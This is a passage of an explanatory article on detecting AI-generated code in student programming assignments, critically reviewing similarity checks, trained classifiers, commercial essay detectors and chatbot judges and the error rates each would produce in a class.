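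It is less clear why high scores now go with poor exam results. Racovan and colleagues conclude that students who rely on AI don't learn to program. But students who are already struggling may also be more likely to turn to AI, which would produce much the same correlation. In 2026 the correlation was −0.518 for the first midterm and −0.522 for the second. If AI use steadily held students back, one might expect it to strengthen over the semester, but the H-scores are averages over the whole semester, so they can't show this reliably. Comparing students who had similar grades before the course would be a better test.

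Both explanations assume that H-scores track AI use across the class, but neither implies that they are reliable for an individual student. A correlation of −0.537 means that H-scores account for about 29% of the variation in exam results. Flagged students averaged 61.9% in the exams and the others 73.5%, a gap small enough that many flagged students could have done well. The average was 54.4% for students with eight or more flagged assignments, but 69.4% for those with only one. Perhaps using AI once does little harm, or more of the students with a single flag had not used AI.

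### Comparing submissions with AI answers to the same task

A teacher can generate AI answers to the assignment and measure how similar each submission is to them, instead of looking for unusual code. In *Using pseudo-AI submissions for detecting AI-generated code*, Bashir (2025) suggests also publishing these "pseudo-AI submissions" with the assignment, so that students can see what not to hand in. Dolos, a plagiarism checker that compares the structure of programs, then measures each submission's similarity to the AI answers.

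Bashir first tried this on 28 problems from an introductory C course, using student programs from 2016 and 2017. These programs are certainly human-written, so they are a better check on false positives than Purdue's averages. The median similarity was 11% between a student's program and an AI answer, 39% between two students' programs, and 65% between two AI answers. Even the closest match between a student's program and an AI answer averaged 22%.

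Asking ChatGPT to vary its answers made less difference than one might expect. Bashir used 14 prompts, including requests to create many functions and to use only `switch` statements for conditions. Another told it to write "as a novice programmer", which raised the median similarity to real student code from 10% to only 17%. The answers fell into five groups, so a teacher would need to keep only one from each.

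One trick that did work was asking for extra features the assignment didn't mention, such as a menu. When Bashir did this, the closest match to the reference answers fell to 42% on average. Having a model strip out the extras brought it back to 90%, but a teacher would first have to notice them.

In the user study, 43 beginners each submitted one version they wrote themselves and one generated by AI for each of two assignments. To make the test harder, the instructor offered bonus marks for AI versions that differed from the reference answers. The least similar AI version came from a prompt that allowed only two-dimensional arrays, and it was still 82% similar to a reference answer.

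Bashir reports an accuracy of over 96%. If every student handed in all four programs, there were 172 verdicts and at most six were wrong. The false-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 7%, depending on how many of the errors were honest versions flagged as AI-generated. The students also labelled their own work and knew that the instructor would compare it with AI answers, so some may have deliberately written something different.

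Both assignments needed more than 16 lines of code. On the six short problems in the first experiment, student programs were much more similar to the AI answers, and Bashir acknowledges that detection is harder on such problems. All the AI reference solutions came from ChatGPT. A class in 2026 will use several models with different styles, so comparing submissions with one model's solutions may miss students who used another.

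### Embeddings and a cutoff of 0.94

Plagiarism checkers compare the structure of two programs piece by piece. An embedding model turns each whole program into a vector, a list of numbers, so that programs with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b measures how closely they agree:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

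In *An Embedding-Based Approach for Identifying LLM-Generated Code in Student Assignments*, Gacek compares 509 Python submissions from an algorithms course in Kraków with AI solutions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash solve the task and then rewrite their solutions several times to imitate a student disguising the code. The system deletes all comments and compares the embedding of every submission with that of every AI version. It flags submissions with a similarity above 0.94 for a closer look.

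Gacek chose 0.94 after looking at the same submissions, and nobody knows which of them involved AI, so there are no error rates. On one assignment with 102 submissions, most similarities fell in a narrow range, between 0.84 and 0.94, and even a submission that contained only the function's header scored about 0.60. Gacek reports that independent work scored between 0.79 and 0.85 and suspected AI work between 0.90 and 0.96. But high similarity was one reason for suspecting those submissions, so part of the gap comes from how Gacek formed the groups.

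The main example illustrates how coincidences accumulate. In a task to simulate fungi spreading through a network of trees, one student's program had a similarity of 0.96 to a GPT-4o version. Both used breadth-first search, a standard method that explores a network outward from its starting points, and both had a variable called `owner`. The student took ten minutes, and the first attempts failed because of a missing import and an undefined name.

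Gacek also takes the name of the function's last parameter as a sign of pasting, because the student called it `fungusNrToCount` and the assignment text calls it `fungusNr`. But the solution that Gacek accepts as independent work uses the same name for that parameter, so the name probably came from a template that both students had received. The student may well have used AI, since the undefined name was `fungusNr`, which code generated from the assignment text would contain. But a student who followed the assignment text by hand could have made the same mistake.

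### When AI programs match one another

If many students use the same model, an ordinary plagiarism checker may flag their programs as similar, even without reference answers. Vahid and colleagues tested this in their white paper with the 20 simulated students. Each one's program matched another ChatGPT program at 90% or more on at least five of the ten assignments. They estimate that about five ChatGPT users in a class are enough to create a risk of matches. But they don't report how often real students matched one another on these assignments, so it is unclear how much of the similarity came from ChatGPT and how much from the tasks.

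Longer programs vary more, but in the test by Sağlam and Schmid, GPT-4's tic-tac-toe programs still rose to the top of the similarity ranking because unrelated student programs were even less alike. The ranking covered 220,780 pairs, which corresponds to 615 student programs and 50 from GPT-4. With two additions to JPlag, one that joins neighbouring matches and one that removes dead code, a teacher who read the top 158 pairs would see 45 of the 50 AI programs at least once, but would need to read 711 pairs to see all 50.

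These numbers depend heavily on how many students use the model. Fifty AI programs form 1,225 pairs, five form only 10, and one forms none. Sağlam and Schmid also removed copied student work from the collection beforehand. In a real class, copied pairs could take some of the top places in the list. Sağlam and Schmid don't report how many honest students a teacher would come across while working down it.

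Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared solutions, because there are usually only a few sensible ways to solve a problem correctly but many ways to get it wrong. Bill Kerney, who teaches at Clovis Community College in California, gives an example in Bethel University's *Emails for SIGCSE list about CS and poor use of ChatGPT* (2023), a collection of messages between computing teachers. By his count, about 15 of 106 students had used ChatGPT in an online exam. Their programs were supposed to keep a certain condition true at all times. They checked it when creating an object, but all omitted the check in the same place when changing one.

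Kerney also designed an assignment to catch AI-generated code. Students had to write a class for a school mascot, with "the mascot for our school" as its default value, and the instructions gave another university's mascot as an example. ChatGPT used the example as the default, although anyone at the college would have known the right answer. A student who reads the output could easily correct this mistake, however, and Kerney expected that shorter pieces of AI-generated code would probably be impossible to detect.

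### An exercise with one natural solution

Suppose a first-year class has just learned about loops, conditions and the remainder operator `%`. The exercise is to write a function that counts the even numbers in a list. Most people will write something like this:

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
    return count
```

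A model given the topics the course has covered will write the same solution as the students. Some students will call the counter `total` or the loop variable `num`, but a plagiarism checker ignores names.

In an invented example, 20 students in a class of 200 used AI. Sixteen of their programs and 108 of the 180 honest ones have the same form as an AI reference answer, so a comparison with that answer would flag all 124. It would catch 80% of the AI programs, but its false-positive rate would be 60%, and only 13% of the flagged programs would be AI-generated, compared with 10% if students were picked at random. A better embedding model or a stricter cutoff wouldn't help, because the flagged AI and honest programs are the same.

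Counting style anomalies goes wrong in the opposite way. The 16 AI programs contain nothing that the course hasn't taught, so the count doesn't flag them. A student who learned Python at school might write `return sum(1 for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)`, which is correct but uses a construct that the class hasn't seen, and the count would flag that student. Combining the two methods on an exercise like this would risk flagging both the most conventional and the most experienced honest students.

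The invented 60% is plausible. On the Dutch course's arithmetic assignment, nearly half the submissions exactly matched a classmate's even before ChatGPT came out. Vahid and colleagues exclude an exercise if more than half the students match someone else at 90% or more, because it has too little variety for similarity to mean anything. Their rule would exclude the counting exercise, on which at least 124 of the 200 programs match.

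Vahid and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes most of the class isn't cheating. If half the class used the same model, their programs could be so similar that the rule would throw out the assignment with the most AI use, because it doesn't distinguish a high match rate caused by the exercise from one caused by the model.

A teacher can separate the two causes by comparing a class's answers from before ChatGPT with today's AI answers to the same exercise. Those students couldn't have used ChatGPT, so the share of their programs that match is an estimate of the false-positive rate for that exercise, provided that the teaching hasn't changed much. If 60% of the old programs match, the teacher should ignore matches on that exercise. If none of 200 do, the true false-positive rate is probably below about 1.5%, and a match is worth following up.

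## Classifiers trained on human and AI code

A teacher who has old student programs and newly generated AI answers to the same exercise can use them to train a classifier. The classifier learns whatever separates the two sets, so the teacher doesn't have to specify how AI code differs from human code. These detectors have the highest published scores, often above 95% accuracy. But they are easy to test badly, because the two sets may differ in ways that have little to do with who wrote the code.

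Building one takes six steps:

1. Collect programs written by people, preferably before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.
2. Have a language model solve the same tasks.
3. Turn each program into a list of numbers.
4. Fit a model to most of the programs, typically 80%.
5. Choose a threshold. Many studies simply flag a program if the model gives it a probability of 0.5 or more of being AI-generated.
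6. Count the errors on programs that the model didn't see in training.

### Turning a program into numbers

The simplest approach is to count tokens. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a token a high value if it is common in one program but rare in the whole collection:

TF-IDF = (uses in this program / tokens in this program) × log(programs in the collection / programs that contain the token)

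Suppose `count` makes up 3 of a program's 40 tokens and occurs in 100 of 1,000 programs. Its TF-IDF value is 0.075 × log 10, or 0.17. An opening bracket that occurs in every program gets a value of 0, because log 1 = 0. Each program becomes a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, that doesn't record the order of the tokens. A random forest or XGBoost then classifies the list.

Oedingen, Engelhardt and colleagues show in *ChatGPT Code Detection* that tokens alone can often distinguish AI code from human code. Their classifier checks which of about 1,400 tokens a program contains and multiplies together how many times as common each one is in AI code as in human code. If 20 tokens are each only 1.2 times as common in AI code, the product is 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1 in favour of AI. This calculation treats the tokens as independent, which exaggerates the odds. The classifier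 was right about 88% of the time, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 19% of the human programs as AI.

A second approach uses the abstract syntax tree. *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Code in a CS1 Course* (Hoq, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested two neural networks that do this, code2vec and ASTNN. Code2vec breaks the tree into paths, each running from one leaf up to a shared node and down to another leaf. In `count += 1`, one path connects `count` to `1` through the assignment. The network turns each path into a vector, learns which paths matter most and combines the vectors into one for the program. ASTNN splits the tree into statements, turns each into a vector and processes the sequence in both directions, so it also uses the order of the statements.

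The third approach starts from a pretrained code encoder, a network that has learned general patterns from a large body of code. CodeBERT, for example, was trained on millions of functions from GitHub. To fine-tune an encoder, researchers add a small layer that outputs "human" or "AI" and continue training on labelled programs. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned CodeBERT and three similar encoders with input limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens. These limits rarely matter for first-year exercises, but in a longer file the encoder does not process any code past the limit.

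More complex methods don't always do better. On the benchmark that Nirob and colleagues used, CodeBERT's vectors gave an F1 of 0.965, slightly below the 0.971 from simple style features. But Hoq and colleagues found that both tree-based networks did better than token counts.

### Results on exercises and coding problems

Hoq and colleagues used 3,162 correct student programs for ten short exercises from a 2019 introductory Java course. In March 2023, they collected 300 ChatGPT solutions to each exercise by repeatedly regenerating its answer. All four detection methods they tried were at least 90% accurate.

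The ASTNN and code2vec results are easy to misread because "student" is the positive class. ASTNN's recall of 0.87 means that it recognized 87% of the student programs and attributed the other 13% to ChatGPT. Its precision of 0.99 means that only 1% of the programs it labeled as student work came from ChatGPT. Code2vec mistook student programs for ChatGPT's about as often as it made the opposite error.

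Oedingen and colleagues used a larger dataset, with about 15,700 Python solutions by humans and as many by GPT-3.5. The solutions covered some 7,000 problems, mostly from programming competitions, and every solution passed its problem's tests. The best classifier, XGBoost with TF-IDF, had an accuracy of 98.3%.

Yu's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Göttingen, *Detecting AI-Generated Code in Student Programming Learning Using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied a setting closer to ordinary teaching, using C submissions from the university's automatic grading platform. Yu used CodeBERT, without fine-tuning, to measure features such as perplexity and entropy. An XGBoost classifier combined these with features such as line length and the share of comments.

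The table shows the error rates implied by each study's published figures.

| Classifier | Human / AI programs in the study | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoq and colleagues, code2vec | 3,162 / 3,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Hoq and colleagues, ASTNN | 3,162 / 3,000 | 13% | 1% |
| Oedingen and colleagues, XGBoost with TF-IDF | 15,700 / 15,700 | 2% | 1% |
| The same, after formatting all code | 15,700 / 15,700 | 6% | 6% |
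| Yu, first test | 100 / 60 | 9% | 23% |
| Yu, second test | 300 / 60 | 5% | 25% |

In a class of 200 with 20 AI submissions, the best of these classifiers would catch nearly all 20 and flag about 4 honest students. If everyone used the formatter Black, it would flag about 11 honest students. Oedingen and colleagues call the effect of formatting slight because accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 94.0%, but the error rate more than tripled. They also retrained the classifier on formatted code, so one trained on unformatted code might do worse when some students use a formatter and others don't.

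Yu then ran the detector on 44,258 real submissions. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, it flagged 7.7% of 416 submissions. Yu presents this as a low rate of AI use, but nearly all of those flags must have been false. In October 2022, still before ChatGPT, the detector flagged 9 of 19 submissions. Yu sets that month aside because the sample is small. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the result suggests that false positives can cluster in particular assignments or groups of students.

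After ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged 20.1% of submissions. The course allowed students to use AI, so those flagged had not necessarily done anything wrong. If the detector still flagged 7.7% of student-written programs and caught 75% of AI programs, the true share of AI code was about 18%. This is close to the share flagged only because the number of student programs wrongly flagged nearly equals the number of AI programs missed. About three in ten flagged programs would be the students' own work.

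Baek, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Explainable Detection of LLM-Generated Code in Python Programming Courses*, report better results from the University of Tokyo. They fine-tuned language models specialized in code, which reached an accuracy of over 99%. Their detector flagged nearly 0% of course submissions from autumn 2022 and over 40% from autumn 2024. The near-zero figure is good evidence of a low false-positive rate, as long as the detector's training data didn't include programs from that term.

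The detector also outputs an explanation for each verdict, which it learned to do from explanations that GPT-4o wrote for the training examples. Instructors judged the detector's explanations to be sound. But a plausible explanation may not describe what led the detector to its verdict, so a teacher should check it against the code.

### Classifiers for code in general

In *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?*, Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues (2023) tested GPTSniffer, a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT, on two collections of Java code. The first had 601 human and 609 ChatGPT solutions to the same textbook exercises. The second had 137 popular human-written snippets from GitHub and 137 ChatGPT answers to unrelated requests. They also tried removing comments, import lines and other features, which is why the first two rows show ranges.

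| Training and test data | Human code flagged | ChatGPT code missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the textbook exercises | 0–1% | 0–2% | 99–100% |
| Both from a mixture of the two collections | 7–18% | 0–2% | 90–96% |
| Trained on textbook exercises, tested on the other collection | 75% | 0% | 62% |

In the last test, GPTSniffer flagged 90 of 120 human programs. One possible reason is that the human textbook solutions began with lines like `package ch_17.exercise17_06;`, which ChatGPT never wrote, so a classifier could learn to attribute any program without such a line to ChatGPT. But accuracy on the textbook exercises stayed at 99% or more after the team removed these lines and much else, so there must have been other differences. The human textbook solutions all came from a single GitHub repository, and the classifier may have learned the style of the few people who wrote them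 and attributed code in any other style to ChatGPT.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that teachers train a classifier on human and AI solutions to their own exercises. This is sensible advice, but the human solutions should come from many students, because a teacher's own model answers would lead to the same problem.

CodeGPTSensor avoids the narrow sample. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, took functions from about 17,000 GitHub projects and had GPT-3.5 write a counterpart to each from its description. They count 288,508 pairs in Python and 222,335 in Java, or about 1.02 million functions. (Their abstract gives 550,000 pairs, or 1.1 million functions, which doesn't match.)

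The detector uses UniXcoder, another pretrained encoder, and trains it by contrastive learning. The aim is to give functions of the same class similar vectors and functions of different classes dissimilar ones. Each training step uses three vectors:

1. UniXcoder processes a function twice, each time randomly switching off about 10% of its internal values. This gives two slightly different vectors for the same function.
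2. It processes a function from the other class to get the third vector.
3. Training reduces the loss, which is max(distance within the class − distance to the other class + 1, 0).

Suppose the two vectors for a human function are 0.2 apart and a ChatGPT function is 0.7 away. The loss is 0.2 − 0.7 + 1 = 0.5, so training pushes the two classes further apart. Once the ChatGPT function is at least 1.2 away, the loss is zero and this example no longer affects training. A final layer turns the vector into a probability.

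The detector reached an F1 of 0.992 in Python and 0.968 in Java. Since the test set had equal numbers of human and AI functions, the detector misclassified roughly 1% of the Python functions and 3% of the Java ones. All the AI code came from one model and all the human code from software projects, so these rates may not apply to coursework.

DroidDetect is a family of encoder-based classifiers trained on much more varied data. Its dataset, DroidCollection, has over a million samples in seven languages from 43 models and three kinds of programming. The variety matters because a detector can be robust only if its training data reflects how people produce code, according to *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where the project is based. *Droid* reports that existing detectors do poorly outside the narrow data they were trained on. In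 *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.99 on its training data but only 0.35 on unfamiliar languages and kinds of code.

### The same problem in training and test sets

Near-perfect scores often come from the way researchers divide their data. If they assign files to the training and test sets at random, solutions to the same exercise can appear in both. The classifier may then recognize particular solutions to that exercise instead of a general difference between human and AI code.

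In an invented example, a dataset has ten exercises, each with 100 student programs and 100 AI programs. In each exercise, 80 of the AI programs share a quirk that no student program has, and the quirk is different for every exercise. One quirk is the variable name `speedLimit`, and another is an extra check for an empty list. A classifier learns only these ten quirks and flags a program only if it finds one of them. The test set has 200 student programs and 200 AI programs.

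| How the data is divided | AI programs caught | Students flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By file: 20% of the programs from each exercise go into the test set | 160 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 90% |
| By problem: two whole exercises go into the test set | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 50% |

When the researchers split the data by problem, the classifier has learned only the quirks of the other eight exercises, which don't occur in the test programs. Its 90% accuracy applies only to exercises that were in its training data.

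Real classifiers also learn differences that carry over to other exercises, so the effect is usually smaller. Oedingen and colleagues first divided their data by file, which gave accuracies about 4 percentage points higher for most models than dividing it by problem. They decided that dividing by file was a flaw and reported the results for the split by problem. For a model with a true accuracy of 94%, a gain of 4 points would make the error rate appear to be 2% instead of 6%.

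The effect could be larger in the study by Hoq and colleagues, who divided their data at random. Oedingen and colleagues had only about two human and two AI solutions per problem, while Hoq and colleagues had about 300 of each. Among 300 ChatGPT answers to the same short exercise, some are almost certainly identical, and Hoq and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates. The training data may therefore have included exact copies of some test programs. Hoq and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may have overfitted to a small set of problems.

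Whether a classifier can fairly be tested on the same exercises it was trained on depends on how a teacher plans to use it. Many courses set the same exercises every year, so a teacher could train a classifier on earlier students' answers and AI answers to those exercises, then use it on this year's submissions. Dividing the data by file, after removing duplicates, imitates this use reasonably well, though training on one year's students and testing on another's would be better. For a new exercise, only a test on problems that are not in the training data is informative.

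### Other differences between the two collections

A classifier can also succeed by learning how old the code is. Xu, Ni and colleagues print two functions that rotate a point around the origin, one written by a human and one by ChatGPT. The human version begins `def rotate(x, y, degree):`, while ChatGPT's has the return type `tuple[float, float]`. Python has fully supported that notation only since version 3.9, released in 2020, and the human functions come from a dataset published in 2019. The notation is therefore an almost certain sign of AI in this dataset, but a student today may simply have learned it from a recent tutorial.

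Where the code comes from can mislead a classifier in a similar way. *Droid* includes an AI-generated file that its detector labelled as human, mainly because of a comment about the software's licence. People who publish code often include such a notice, but students rarely do. If the classifier has learned to associate licence notices with people, homework without one could look more like AI code.

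A third problem is using the same prompt for every AI sample. Xu, Ni and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to act as a software developer each time, and Oedingen and colleagues also used a single prompt. A classifier trained on those answers learns how the model responds to that prompt, but students phrase their requests in many ways, and some paste in their own half-finished code. Researchers can check for this problem by training a classifier on answers to some prompts and testing it on answers to others.

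Hoq and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write code as a novice would. It still used the ternary operator, a one-line form of if-else, where most of the students used nested `if` statements. They call this result preliminary and give no error rates for the novice-style code.

Student code is also often less finished than AI code. If a dataset includes failed attempts by students but only complete answers from a model, the classifier may learn to recognize working programs rather than AI authorship. Hoq and colleagues and Oedingen and colleagues both avoided this by keeping only correct solutions, but a correct program can still be untidy. Yu compares two solutions to the Josephus problem, a counting puzzle. The human solution has commented-out debugging lines and, in its full version, the task description in German, while the AI solution has neither. A student who tidies up before submitting removes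 those signs of human authorship.

Even the length of a program can indicate who wrote it. In the Java dataset, student programs averaged 17 lines and ChatGPT's averaged 10. The longest ChatGPT program had 27 lines, so any longer program was a student's. In Göttingen, by contrast, the programs that the detector flagged had about 15 more non-empty lines than the ones it passed. A classifier that learned from the Java dataset to treat short programs as AI-generated would probably do badly in Göttingen. A simple check is to train a classifier on length alone. If it does nearly as well as the full classifier, the full classifier's high score is weak evidence that it can recognize authorship.

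The proportions of human and AI code in the test set matter too. Most of these studies use about half of each. Oedingen and colleagues found that XGBoost's probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, so about 90% of the programs it scored as 90% likely to be AI-generated really were. This calibration holds only for a collection that is half AI, where a score of 90% means that such programs are nine times as common in the AI half as in the human half. In a class with nine human programs for every AI one, the two ratios cancel out and the real probability is 50%. Teachers who see "90% AI" can't know this unless the tool shows its assumed base rate.

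*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) shows how accuracy can mislead on an unbalanced test set. A model that had to attribute each program to a person or one of ten groups of AI models had an accuracy of 88.4% but a macro F1 of 0.086. Since people wrote 88.4% of the programs, the model would have done about as well by answering "human" every time.

### Human samples that contain AI code

All these tests depend on correct labels. The labels on AI samples are nearly always right, because the researchers generated the code themselves, but human samples from after 2022 may be mislabelled. *AgenTag* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and found that at least 5% of those labelled as human included a disclosure of AI use. Of the 40 "human" requests that its detector rated most AI-like, 14 had such a disclosure. Students who use AI against the rules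 are unlikely to say so, which makes mislabelled coursework harder to find.

Mislabelled samples in the test set make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a model wrote 50 of the 1,000 programs labelled "human". A perfect detector would flag all 50 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 5%. If a teacher then raised the threshold until the detector flagged only 1% of the "human" programs, it would miss most of the AI code without helping honest students, whose work it wasn't flagging before.

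If AI code in the training set is labelled as human, the classifier will probably miss more AI code. The effect may be limited. One classifier for introductory C++ courses, trained on thousands of student submissions and as many AI solutions, reportedly still performed well when its human samples included AI-generated programs. *Droid* recommends using the classifier's uncertainty to find training samples that may be mislabelled. Yu chose XGBoost partly because it tolerates some wrong labels, and acknowledges that the 100 student programs in the first test may include AI-assisted work.

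No training method can correct wrong labels in a test set, though. Submissions from before November 2022 are the safest human samples for measuring false positives, but they become less representative every year as courses change, editors format more code automatically, and students pick up habits from the AI code they read. A teacher who wants current samples has to collect them under supervision, for example in a lab without internet access. These programs will probably be shorter and rougher than homework, so a low false-positive rate on them may not hold for work that students had a week to polish.

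## General AI detectors, chatbots and teachers as judges

Training a classifier on old submissions is more work than most teachers will do to check one assignment. They are more likely to paste a suspicious program into an AI detector made for essays, ask a chatbot about it, or read it closely.

### Essay detectors on Python code

Pan, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, ran the largest early test of essay detectors on code. They collected 5,069 Python problems with human solutions, mostly from Kaggle and LeetCode, and had ChatGPT solve each one. They made 12 more versions of the AI solutions by changing the prompt or editing the output. They ran all the solutions through five detectors and counted a program as AI-generated if its score was above 0.5.

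The table shows the results for ChatGPT's unmodified answers. Pan and colleagues treat human code as the positive class, so their "true-positive rate" is the share of human programs that a detector labeled as human. The figures here treat AI-generated code as the positive class instead.

| Detector | What it is | Human code flagged (FPR) | AI code flagged (TPR) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | commercial essay detector | 0.7% | under 1% | 0.50 |
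| GPT-2 Detector | classifier trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model | 8.7% | 9.6% | 0.50 |
| GLTR | measures how highly GPT-2 ranks each word | 35.4% | 36.2% | 0.50 |
| DetectGPT | perturbation test for prose | 72.4% | 70.3% | 0.49 |
| Sapling | commercial essay detector | 52.2% | 73.3% | 0.61 |

Four of the five detectors have an accuracy of about 0.5. They flagged human and AI code at almost the same rate, so a flag carried no information about who wrote the program. They would still affect a class very differently, because GPTZero passed almost everything, while DetectGPT flagged nearly three quarters of the human programs. Sapling did better than chance, but in a class of 200 with 20 AI submissions, it would flag 15 of the AI programs and 94 human-written ones.

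The accuracy of some detectors depended heavily on the prompt. GLTR's accuracy fell to 0.48 when the prompt asked ChatGPT to mimic a human, and rose to 0.77 when it asked for unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check a program automatically. Unit tests are repetitive, so they were probably easy for GPT-2 to predict. GLTR would not have this advantage if a student handed in only the function.

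Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in a much smaller test at the University of British Columbia. They gave GPTZero 14 student solutions and 10 from ChatGPT. All the scores were far below the threshold for AI-generated work, and GPTZero rated the ChatGPT solutions as slightly less suspicious than the students'.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (Orenstrakh, Karnalim and colleagues, 2023) is often cited in research on detecting AI-generated code, but it didn't test code. It compared eight detectors on 124 student submissions from before ChatGPT and 40 ChatGPT samples, 10 of which the team had put through a paraphrasing tool. The student submissions were written reports and exam answers from computer science courses. The team had rejected more than 2,000 other submissions from programming and related courses, often because too little context remained once they had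 removed the code. The abstract still states that all the detectors are less accurate with code, and Sağlam and Schmid repeat this as a finding.

For comparison, in tests on prose, GPTZero wrongly flagged 52 of 114 English texts by students (46%) and caught 45% of the ChatGPT texts, so it was no better than guessing there either. Copyleaks, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged only one of the 114 and caught 95% of the ChatGPT texts. These tests date from April 2023, and the companies have changed their products since.

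Cuellar Argotty (2025), in *AI-Generated code detection*, tested seven widely used detectors on Python solutions by first-semester students, which are much closer to the work a first-year teacher marks. The study was a bachelor's thesis at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia and also appeared as a conference paper with Rubén Manrique. Some detectors had high precision and others caught a large share of the AI code, but none did both consistently. Simple changes to the code made the detectors perform worse. Two years of development had therefore not produced a general detector that a teacher could rely on for beginners' programs.

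### Why detectors trained on prose misread code

Pan and colleagues blame the mismatch between code and the text that the detectors were trained on. Code follows strict rules and lacks the features that essay detectors measure. For example, the original GPTZero combined perplexity with burstiness, which it measured across sentences, and a Python function has no sentences.

The mismatch also makes the threshold wrong. Suppose a detector flags any text with a perplexity below 20, because students' essays average 40 and AI essays average 10 (invented figures). If its scoring model was trained on a lot of code, it might give student programs a perplexity of 3 and AI programs 2, so the detector would flag every program. If the model was trained on little code, the values might be 60 and 45, and the detector would flag none. On a test set that is half AI, its accuracy would be 50% in both cases.

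In both cases, though, the AI programs still have lower perplexity than the human ones, so a threshold chosen on code would help tell them apart. This may be why Fast-DetectGPT, also developed for prose, ranks code fairly well. Pan and colleagues tested the five detectors' verdicts at a fixed cutoff, so their results don't rule out that some of them rank code usefully. But a teacher who uses a commercial website usually can't change the company's threshold.

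A classifier trained on essays can also give nearly the same output for every program, because the phrases and sentence patterns it learned may not occur in code. Orenstrakh and colleagues found a similar problem with Spanish texts. Copyleaks, which had wrongly flagged one of 114 English texts, flagged all ten Spanish texts written by students. The GPT-2 Detector classified all 20 Spanish texts as human-written, including the ten from ChatGPT. A low false-positive rate on English essays is therefore not evidence of a low rate on code or other kinds of text.

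### What the detector companies say about code

Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check essays, is the clearest about its detector's limits. According to its guide, which covers an update from October 2026, the detector removes anything that looks like code before calculating a score, and the company is "not pursuing ChatGPT code detection at this time". The detector needs at least 300 words of prose and accepts Word, PDF, plain text and rich text files.

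If a student hands in a 500-word report with 300 lines of code, Turnitin's percentage describes only the report. Even a score of 0% or 100% doesn't indicate who wrote the program. The company's claimed false-positive rate of below 1%, which it checks on 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT, also applies only to prose.

GPTZero describes its model as trained on varied text "with a focus on English prose", which fits its poor results on Python.

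Copyleaks, which announced a separate detector for source code (Copyleaks, 2023), makes a much stronger claim, advertising an accuracy of "up to 99.8%" across several programming languages. The figure is a best case and does not give the false-positive rate. In *Codeleaks*, the company now markets its code product for code governance and licence compliance, which concern software companies more than teachers.

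Pangram (2025) gives error counts. The company, which also sells an essay detector, tested its product on human code from GitHub and on AI code. For the AI code, it had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, summarize a piece of code and then write new code from the summary. The last row below is the second row minus the first.

| Code length | Human code flagged | FPR | AI code missed | FNR |
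|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 lines | 39 of 13,178 | 0.3% | 830 of 9,819 | 8.5% |
| All lengths | 99 of 25,652 | 0.4% | 4,825 of 20,667 | 23.3% |
| 40 lines or fewer | 60 of 12,474 | 0.5% | 3,995 of 10,848 | 36.8% |

If these rates held in a class of 200 with 20 short AI programs, Pangram would catch about 13 of them and flag one honest student. That would be better than almost any independent result for short programs. But the company tested its own product, the models date from 2024, and GitHub files vary far more than 180 answers to the same exercise. Pangram also doesn't say whether it trained the detector on similar GitHub code.

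Pangram says it misses some AI-generated code because short code is often boilerplate, which looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Its *AI code detection for engineering teams* recommends submitting at least 40 to 50 lines and says the tool is designed to be cautious about flagging short, standard code. A "human" verdict on a ten-line exercise may therefore mean only that the detector had too little code to analyze.

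### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot needs no training data and will judge any program. It will also explain its answer, which can make a guess look like an analysis. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) tested eight language models as judges on a public dataset of 18 programming problems in C++, Java and Python. Each problem had one human solution and one from each of seven generators, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and StarCoder, for a total of 18 human and 126 AI programs.

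Djire used four prompts to ask each judge whether a language model had written the code. One contained only that question. In the other three, Djire also told the judge to look first at words (names, comments, keywords and libraries), at structure and formatting, or at words together with the program's apparent purpose. Djire used each prompt three times and averaged the results.

The table gives the range of F1 scores across the seven generators for five of the judges. F1 is calculated for the human class, so a judge that labels every program human scores 0.67, and one that labels every program AI scores 0.

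| Judge | Direct question | Words first | Structure first | Words and purpose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.75–0.95 | 0.50–0.73 | 0.46–0.67 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.43–0.64 | 0.64–0.94 | 0.48–0.71 | 0.65–0.88 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.00 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.57–0.79 | 0.62–0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.67–0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.06–0.11 | 0.11–0.20 | 0.11–0.20 | 0.29–0.50 |

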